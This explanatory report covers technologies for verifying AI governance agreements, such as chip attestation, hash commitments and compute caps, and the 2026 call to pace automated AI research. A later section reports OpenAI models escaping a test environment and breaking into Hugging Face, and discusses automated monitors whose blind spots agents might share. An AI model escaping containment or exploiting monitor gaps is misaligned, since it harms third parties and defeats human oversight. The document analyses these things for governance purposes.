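# Joint research on technologies for governing fast-advancing AI

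## What AI governance technologies are

AI governance technologies are technical tools for setting, monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Some are equipment, such as a device that copies the traffic on a data centre's cables. Others are methods, such as a test of whether an AI model can help somebody build a weapon. AI companies already run such tests on their own models, but many of the other tools exist only as designs or early prototypes.

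Two rival companies, A and B, might agree to run only models that have passed a certain safety test. Each wants the other to comply, but could gain by secretly breaking the agreement itself. Neither can see into the other's data centre, and a tour would not help much, because a rack of machines running an approved model looks just like one running a forbidden model. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the same problem arises when building models, since benign and criminal projects need the same hardware and differ, at most, in their code and data.

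So what would A have to establish about B? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the problem into parts. Applied to the two companies, they come to this:

- B's models, and the answers they give, came about in the way B declares.
- B's test results are genuine.
- The work B declares accounts for everything its known data centres did.
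- B has no data centre that A does not know about.

B could cheat through a gap in any one of these. It could pass the test with a safe model and then serve a different one, or run the approved model on nine floors and something else on the tenth. B also will not hand its models, its code or its customers' data to a competitor, so A's tool has to settle the question while disclosing very little else.

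### Tools, laws and government use of AI

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a survey by more than thirty researchers, defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It defines governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Governance in this sense includes laws, treaties, inspectorates and courts, which the tools support much as accounting software supports a financial regulator. The survey excludes governments' own use of AI, such as a tax office answering letters with a chatbot.

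A tool can show that B's model is not the one that passed the test, but not whether the test was a good one or what should happen to B next. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own subject. Inspectors might verify beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with less than a set amount of computation, and still not know whether the cap made anybody safer.

Reuel and colleagues also set aside most work on making AI systems safer. Governance technology could be used to prove to a rival that the model in service is the one trained to refuse requests for weapon designs, but the training itself is safety work. The researchers warn against expecting technical fixes for political problems, and they point out that some of the tools could do harm. A mechanism that lets officials watch the largest AI projects, for example, might also let them spy on people who use the same hardware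 for legitimate purposes.

The vocabulary has not settled. "Technical AI governance" is broader than "AI governance technology" because it includes analysis as well as tools. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on such tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published afterwards by the hardware firm Amodo, uses the narrower term "AI verification technologies" for tools for proving claims about AI development to somebody who does not trust the person making them.

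### Chips, data centres and models

The most advanced AI systems run on AI chips, high-end processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Many descend from chips first designed for computer graphics. Developers link thousands of AI chips into a cluster and house it in a data centre, a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Researchers call the resulting processing power "compute". They measure it in chips or in operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

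Developers use this compute for training and inference. In training, the chips use data to repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. In inference, the chips run the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task, without changing the weights. A single training or inference job is called a workload. The companies that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier developers.

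The distinction between training and inference matters because a rule may well treat them differently. An agreement could let both companies keep serving customers while restricting the training of stronger models. The same chips can do either, so somebody would have to tell the workloads apart without reading the customers' messages.

### How one party proves something to another

Researchers borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A verifier may be a national regulator, a foreign government or an international body. In the example above, each company plays both roles. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule, but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. This assumption is useful because it means that a good chance of detection may be enough,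 without the verifier having to make cheating impossible.

Suppose B wants to put on record today which model passed the test, without showing the model to A. B can give A a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that a standard formula produces from the data. In a toy version, the whole model is the number 4271, and the formula squares it and keeps the middle four digits. The square is 18,241,441, so B gives A the number 2414. Months later, an inspector whom both companies trust opens B's file and repeats the calculation. The result is 2414 if the model is still 4271, but 2499 if B has swapped in 4272.

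The toy formula is easy to break. A could try all ten thousand possible numbers and list those that give 2414, and B could use the same list to find a substitute with the right fingerprint. Real formulas make both searches infeasible. SHA-256, a common one, has 2^256 possible outputs, a 78-digit number. When the data could only be one of a few things, such as "passed" or "failed", B also mixes in a long secret random number, since otherwise A could fingerprint each possibility and compare the results with B's fingerprint.

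A hash commitment fixes data in place but does not make it true. If B commits to a false logbook, the false logbook will always match its fingerprint. Someone or something outside B's control therefore has to produce the record, or at least witness it.

One candidate is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about what it is or what software it runs. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a secret key in an isolated part of the chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's hash and signs it with that key. A remote verifier can then check the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of the approved program.

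Reuel and colleagues describe how attestation might settle the case of the two companies. B loads its model and the software that handles inputs and outputs onto protected computers, where an auditor tests the whole system. The computers then issue a certificate of exactly what the auditor tested, and the auditor files it in a public registry. Anyone who later receives an answer from the system can also ask for a certificate. If B has changed anything, that certificate will not match the one in the registry.

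This scheme is hard to use in practice because it requires a lot of extra computation and developers update their models more often than auditors can repeat an audit. It also depends on the chip's security, since anyone who extracts the secret key can sign anything. The certificates cover only the machines inside the scheme, so A learns nothing from them about the tenth floor.

### A map of the field

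Reuel and colleagues organize the field along two axes. One lists six capacities, the things that people who govern AI need to be able to do. The table pairs each one with a counterpart from restaurant inspection.

| Capacity | In a restaurant | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A laboratory tests the chicken for salmonella | Evaluators find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack |
| Access | The inspector may enter the kitchen | Outside researchers can examine a model or its training data |
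| Verification | The inspector checks the owner's claim that the fridge stayed cold all week | An auditor confirms that the model in service is the one that passed |
| Security | A lock keeps strangers out of the storeroom | Defences stop thieves from copying a model's weights |
| Operationalisation | Officials turn "food must be safe" into a maximum fridge temperature | Officials turn "no dangerous models" into a test and a pass mark |
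| Ecosystem monitoring | The city counts cases of food poisoning | Analysts track how much compute developers use and where chips go |

Reuel and colleagues use an example about data to distinguish assessment from verification, which are easy to confuse. Assessment means discovering what data went into a model. Verification starts from a developer's claim that a particular dataset went into it, and confirms or refutes that claim.

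The other axis lists targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment, which covers a system's use in the world. Most of the open problems concern one capacity applied to one target. For example, verification of compute includes finding out where a chip is and what it has been calculating, while verification of deployment includes the certificate scheme above and the labelling of AI-generated pictures. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring apply to all the targets.

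The capacities can conflict, since giving outsiders more access to a model makes it harder to secure. The map includes 101 example research questions, and its creators describe many of the tools as hypothetical. One of them, Lisa Soder, repeated this caution in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary for the European think tank interface. She wrote that hardware might in principle verify how developers use compute or confirm the results of an audit, but that its use for those purposes was largely unproven.

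### From verifiable claims to a research field

The idea of deliberately building such tools goes back at least to April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was published. The paper responded to a complaint that technology companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether they followed them. Its writers, who came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google, proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be proven false and which people can check against evidence.

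Their ten recommendations included outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems, sharing information about accidents, and security features for AI chips. Much of this concerned a company's standing with its users and regulators, but they also wanted a developer to be able to verify that its competitors follow good practice "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage", which is what A wants to know about B. They noted that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about, and that having a way to check a claim does not guarantee that anyone will check it, or act if it proves false.

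Compute was a small part of that paper. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a laboratory measure the compute used by one project in great detail. An auditor who knew how much computing power the laboratory owned could then check whether its declared projects accounted for all of it, and if not, ask how the rest was used. In an appendix on arms control, they called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can do only a known number of operations per second, and people can count, track and inspect chips, whereas code, data and finished models are very easy to copy. They described all these ideas as exploratory.

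Within three years it had become the main line of work. Shavit proposed a monitoring system for large-scale training in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records that explained the snapshots, and governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. He modeled it on nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country is using its centrifuges to enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. He presented the system as a set of open problems, not as something ready to build.

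*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for starting with compute. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable, unlike a published algorithm, because a seller can refuse to supply chips. It is also quantifiable, and only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making the most advanced chips, so there are few places to watch.

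There is a strong argument for monitoring compute to hold frontier developers to a rule, but monitoring would not cover AI as a whole. Shavit concedes that his system would miss small training runs, runs on the many chips already sold without the necessary security features, and copies of a finished model. Sastry and colleagues add that specialised models can be dangerous even with little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a developer needs for a given result.

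From 2024 the work became more specialised. In November of that year, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a first overview of ways to verify an international agreement. In the later version, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the team judged that low-tech methods would probably be critical if governments needed verification soon. Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025 after a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They thought that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round verification hardware until researchers had made substantial progress.

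By mid-2026 people were working on the hardware in some detail. MIRI's team alone published six reports between 28 May and 27 June, including one on detecting hidden training from a chip's activity readings. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, researchers presented *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design in which the verifier hashes and timestamps all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the prover must later produce workloads that match it. They describe AI verification as a recently emerged research agenda and divide it the same way as Baker and colleagues. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, reports that it is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips, which is far smaller than a data centre but more than existed in 2020.

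The rest of this report covers tools that several developers or states would have to rely on together. This excludes many AI governance technologies. For example, a regulator can choose software that detects AI-generated pictures and require companies to use it without consulting anyone abroad. Attestation between rival states, by contrast, requires both sides to trust the tool. If Chinese inspectors suspect that the American maker of a chip kept a copy of the chip's secret key, they can't rely on the chip's signature, however good the engineering, and American inspectors would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. Both sides need to be able to examine the tool, and preferably to help build it.

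## Why researchers and companies ask for joint work now

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing or timing development across all the leading developers, without permanently banning it.

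### The statement and the calls before it

The list of signatories has grown to 1,386 and includes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company helped with the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

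Most employees did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a first-day count that took staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. These figures are weak evidence of what the other employees think, but so many senior people signed that the statement is hard to dismiss as a fringe view.

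Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. OpenAI wrote that AI progress may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that help build their successors.

The signatories do not ask anybody to slow down now. They don't propose a limit on development, an event that would trigger one, or a body that would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*) that the signatories he had talked to want only the ability to pause later. Nate Soares of MIRI thought this was too soft. He would have preferred them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

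The two companies had made similar calls in June. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to do so itself if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Four days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and, when necessary, slow them.

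The argument behind all these calls has five steps:

- AI may soon automate its own development.
- AI capabilities could then outrun people's understanding and control.
- No company or country will slow down alone.
- The tools for slowing down together do not exist.
- They will take years to build.

### How much of AI development AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. In March, the company asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four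 times as much. Anthropic suspects the real figure was somewhat lower, because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tests its models on small research problems. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training.

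In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

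People still seem better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic showed Mythos Preview the work leading up to 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

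In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and it did not work without people in any area. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how its staff had done them, and had a separate Claude model assign the ratings. A rise that steep probably reflects a real change, but Anthropic used its own product to rate its own work.

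OpenAI mostly gives dates rather than measurements. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. By September, the company was claiming to have an AI "research intern" that works under human direction (Fortune, 2026). The company also reported strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions, a much more ambitious goal than the one described in June.

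### Automation without acceleration

AI could do all the research and progress might still slow down, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. The question is whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. In their baseline model, it is if

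a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when algorithms are 1% better, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is well below 1 in most industries because researchers find the easy ideas first. *b* is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when AI is 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1% better. With the invented values *a* = 0.3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the total *a* + *bc* is 0.8, so algorithms keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, so that *b* = 2, the total is 1.3 and the growth rate keeps rising.

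Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common score for AI capabilities. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared, which would mean the loop cannot yet sustain itself. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4.

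This is real evidence against an acceleration already under way, but weak evidence about what will happen next year. Cunningham and colleagues also find signs that the return per point has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop could also stall in several places. Experiments need compute, training needs data, and people may have to do whatever AI does badly. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go five times as fast, and no improvement to the AI would make it go any faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that such friction will make progress look closer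 to a straight line than an exponential. He thinks that adding agents and compute brings more waste and repetition. He still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

Governments that wait for clear evidence may act late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that in its model a loop of AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. Fast progress can also occur without such a loop, so a government that watched only headline results could miss a self-amplifying loop or infer one that doesn't exist.

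Together, the figures show that AI already does much of the engineering, but not that it will soon set off a runaway acceleration. The signatories' request is still reasonable if such an acceleration is likely enough to justify some research on tools, which would cost far less than a slowdown.

### Whether people can keep up

Anthropic's September figures also cover how people supervise AI at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, reviewing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000. Another automated system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

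AI already does nearly all the monitoring, and people see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. This may be a sensible use of their time, but it means their control is only as good as the monitors. If a monitor shares a blind spot with the agents, perhaps nobody will notice. This worry became more concrete in July, when OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into the software company Hugging Face. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the statement said that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

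Automation could also help safety research. Altman and Pachocki argue that researchers will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions. The experiment with the weak supervisor is some evidence for their view. But much depends on how companies use the extra capacity. In one week in July, Anthropic spent about 6% of its AI research compute on safety work. Within the part of the research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. As 凤凰网 notes, safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so these shares do not measure the whole safety effort.

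Nobody has shown that control of AI must fall behind its progress. Anthropic says that models might discover solutions people have missed, or that small faults might compound as each model builds the next. It adds that people may not be able to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

### Why each developer races

We can score each outcome by how good it is for companies A and B from the previous section. If both pace, they each get 3, because they have time to make their systems safe. If one races while the other paces, the one that races gets 4 and the one left behind gets 0. If both race, they each get 1.

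| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios uses. A promise to pace doesn't help, because each company would still gain by breaking it in secret.

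Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose A races in secret, and B has some chance of finding out in time to start racing too, which leaves them with 1 each. If that chance is one in three, A can expect ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3, exactly what it gets by pacing honestly. If the chance is any higher, A does better by pacing honestly. But if racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection has to exceed about 78%. The more strongly a company believes that whoever builds the first self-improving AI will win everything, the more reliably the tools have to detect secret racing.

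AI developers face financial and competitive pressure not to slow down. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear China will take the lead if they slow down alone. Anthropic points out that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead.

Companies sometimes slow down alone. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. But such a pause fixes a company's own problem and can end as soon as the company is satisfied. A company seems less likely to wait alone for years while legislators or its competitors' safety teams catch up.

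The scores might also be wrong. If a company thinks that racing alone could produce a system it can't control, it may value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. Pacing is then its best choice as long as it expects the other to pace, and it will race only out of fear that the other is racing. Verification would still be useful for reassuring each company that the other is pacing, and an agreement would be much easier to reach.

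### Tools that take years

Most of the tools in the previous section are still designs or prototypes, so the signatories are right that the world cannot yet control the pace of AI development in a way that rivals could check. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.

Governments do have cruder tools. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures kept finished models from customers, but they could not reveal what a company was training in private or restrict developers in other countries.

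It is less certain how long better tools would take. Anthropic's main evidence is that the equipment and trust behind arms-control regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build. The comparison is loose, and some of the work, such as setting up staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, could go much faster. Hardware that can withstand a determined government would probably take longer than that work.

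Even a short research programme would be long by the standards of AI. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Take a research programme that lasts 24 months:

- If the length doubles every four months, it doubles six times, so it grows by a factor of 2⁶ = 64.
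- If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and grows by a factor of about 11.

Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. A 64-fold increase, at the faster rate, would bring that to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. An 11-fold increase, at the slower rate, would bring it to 132 hours, or just over three working weeks. A team that set out to build tools for one kind of AI system would therefore finish when a different kind was in use. If the team started a year later, the length of tasks AI could manage would already have grown by a factor of eight at the faster rate, or a little over three at the slower one.

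This calculation extends a trend that may change. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, already at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Even the slower rate is a good reason not to wait until the need is obvious.

### Objections from inside and outside

Some signatories have serious doubts about what they signed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes the governance around them won't become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, saw the statement mainly as a way to let everyone know that others also see a possible need to coordinate. He wants the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily,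 before the government gets involved.

Achiam's and Sawyer's doubts are about pacing itself, and research could settle some of them. If the tools turn out to be unworkable or too intrusive, it is better to learn that from a trial than during an emergency. Schulman's suggestion raises problems under competition law, which is one reason to involve a government. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signatory, lists antitrust among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

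Others see no need for this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. In September, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argued that the industry would pace itself safely, although Altman has also called for an international organisation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

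If the risks are a hoax, the tools are a waste of money. The evidence on acceleration can't rule that out, but it is too strong to justify certainty that nothing will happen. Zuckerberg's position is closer to the signatories' than it looks, since outside evaluators also need tools, and Amodei has proposed placing such evaluators inside the companies. But an evaluator that Meta trusts does not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Self-pacing has the same weakness unless the companies can check on one another.

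Some critics also doubt Anthropic's motives. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying of the company's June call, "you want the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic doesn't want a pause and was posturing before selling shares to the public. He may be right, but at present Anthropic can promise to slow down if others verifiably do, confident that nobody can hold it to the promise. Working verification would test whether Anthropic would keep it.

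Jeremy Howard, a programmer and AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, proposes a much simpler rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research while everybody else gets access to it. He doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he objects that Anthropic concentrates power by reserving for itself the use of its best model in AI research. Concentration of power is a real danger, and any pacing rule that froze the current ranking of companies would make it worse. Compliance with Howard's rule would still need checking, since outsiders can't see what a company does with its best model internally.

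Finally, people may use a brake simply because they have one. One OpenAI signatory promised his followers that he would fight against a permanent pause and a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates". Recent events give this worry some support. In July Amodei signed a statement asking for the option to slow down, and by September his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown. He did so without the tools, though, so their absence does not stop people from trying to slow AI development. It leaves them with blunter tools, such as export controls. The best protection is probably to agree in advance on limits to the brake. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

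### Building early and building jointly

Most of the arguments so far are reasons to start early. The tools take a long time to develop, and the need for them may be hard to foresee. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* that nobody can reliably build such capabilities during a crisis. But one company or government could start early by itself. The reasons for working together are separate and depend on what the tools are for.

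One reason for joint work is that a state will doubt the readings of a tool its rival built alone, as with the chip's secret key in the previous section. The state may also suspect its rival of using the tool to steal its secrets.

Joint work also lets companies share the cost. A company that pays for a verification tool alone gets only part of the benefit, while its rivals get the rest for free. It has little commercial reason to build a tool that mainly lets competitors check on it. Companies acting alone will therefore spend too little, even if they all want the tool to exist.

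Another reason for joint work is the need for common standards. If an agreement required developers to slow down once AI led half of their research, Anthropic could compare its index with this limit, though Claude does the rating. OpenAI defines and measures its own milestone, the research intern. Readers can't tell from the two announcements which company is further along. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that all the companies could report, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. In September, OpenAI committed to advocating compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to deciding when development should slow or stop.

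*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds a less obvious reason to compare figures. When companies share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. Each company could honestly report that its own improvement loop was too weak to sustain itself, and an overseer who looked at companies one at a time would miss the combined effect.

Joint work is slower and exposes each side's secrets to the other, so it can conflict with starting early. Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, thinks it could begin with just the United States and China. Companies could also do some of the engineering now and publish the designs, so foreign experts can inspect them before any treaty exists. Which tools they should build first depends on the rule they want to check.

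## Choosing a rule that can be checked

Inspectors can check a rule only if it can be stated as true-or-false claims about particular chips, models or training runs. An aim such as "slow automated AI development" is too general to check. Baker and colleagues work with claims about the models, data and code that a developer creates or uses on a large scale, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for months. Many policies can be put in this form. For example, an order to halt a dangerous model becomes the claims that the developer has not trained the model any further and that no data centre is producing new answers with it. For most rules, the inspector's job is then mainly to find out which models, data and code the developer really used, and to test them.

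### Four claims that a tool could test

In automated AI development, AI agents write code and plan experiments, which takes inference. The experiments themselves often train small models. In the end the company trains a new frontier model with whatever the agents discovered. Companies A and B from the earlier sections could try to slow this process by agreeing on one or more of these claims:

- These chips run inference only.
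- The model in service here passed the agreed tests.
- Training followed the declared code and data.
- Total compute stayed under a cap.

If B's chips run inference only, B can keep serving customers but cannot train new models on those chips. The simplest check is to meter the chips' electricity use. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, large training runs usually draw more power than inference and produce coordinated peaks, because thousands of chips work in step. Telling the two apart may be easy if the developer is hiding nothing, but nobody knows whether the method would work against one that disguised its training as inference or tampered with the meter.

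An inference-only rule would still let B run tens of thousands of agents on those chips, have them look for better algorithms, and save the results for a training run after the rule expired. The agents could not run experiments that require training, which would probably slow them considerably.

A rule requiring tests mostly slows the release of new models. It slows AI development only if it also covers the models a company uses internally. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, a working draft from MIRI) gives an example of such a rule. Each new model would have to pass the tests before it could help build its successor. If testing took two months, a company could develop at most six generations of models a year, however fast its agents worked. A would need evidence that B's test results were genuine. It would also need to know that B was using the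 same model the testers saw, with the same software for using tools.

But B could still train whatever it liked, and it could put an approved model to a forbidden use. Cankaya considers such misuse the hardest violation to detect, because the model and the chips are both legitimate and only the purpose is wrong.

Honest declarations of code and data do not by themselves slow AI development, since B could truthfully declare that it was training the most powerful model ever built. But other rules depend on them, such as a ban on training with data about how to make viruses more dangerous. The inspector would need the code, the data, intermediate copies of the model, and some way to confirm that these produce the final weights. Small breaches would be hard to catch because training on a little forbidden data takes very little compute. Baker and colleagues' methods might confirm that 90% of a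 frontier model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily all of it.

Code and data do not always show what a developer is trying to achieve. One practice rule that the Institute for Progress suggests for a competition would allow reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, only if the aim was to make AI safer. The institute adds that this aim may be impossible to verify, even in principle.

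A compute cap can apply to one training run or to everything a developer does in a year. It slows the largest projects most. Checking it takes fairly simple evidence of how many chips there are, how long they ran and how heavily they were used, plus some assurance that no other chips exist. A cap misses improvements in algorithms, and it treats a dangerous project the same as a harmless one of the same size. Cankaya thinks that total training compute, or the split between training and inference, is too coarse by itself to expose secret AI development. He would have the tools capture evidence of every workload, so that inspectors could later check compliance with almost any rule. He also asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

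A and B would probably do best to combine claims. They could cap the size of training runs and require every model to pass tests before it works on AI research. Approved models could still do as much research as their owners wanted. To limit that too, A and B would have to find out what each inference job was for.

### Moving resources or halting development

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the employees' statement for the Institute for Progress. They found good evidence that AI is taking over AI research, and cited a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. The evidence that this speeds up progress was mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggested a steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup as of August 2026. They found the risks plausible but hard to measure: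 dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner, and people could lose oversight of the research.

The institute considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy. If pacing is ever necessary, it proposes two steps:

- Decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
- When a developer crosses a threshold, give it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. They could go into spreading existing AI more widely, or into work that makes further automation safer.

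A threshold might be the point at which an AI system finds an efficient way to break a common form of encryption, or helps make an effective biological weapon on a small budget. It could also be a limit on how fast AI itself improves. The institute offers these as illustrations, not as proposed limits. Even under such a policy, AI could improve much faster than it does today.

In a shorter version of the argument, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". One of their worries is that governments would do it badly. They also worry about what happens without preparation, because frightened politicians might reach for something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. So for now they recommend only preparatory measures that meet five criteria:

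- They target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small.
- They do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

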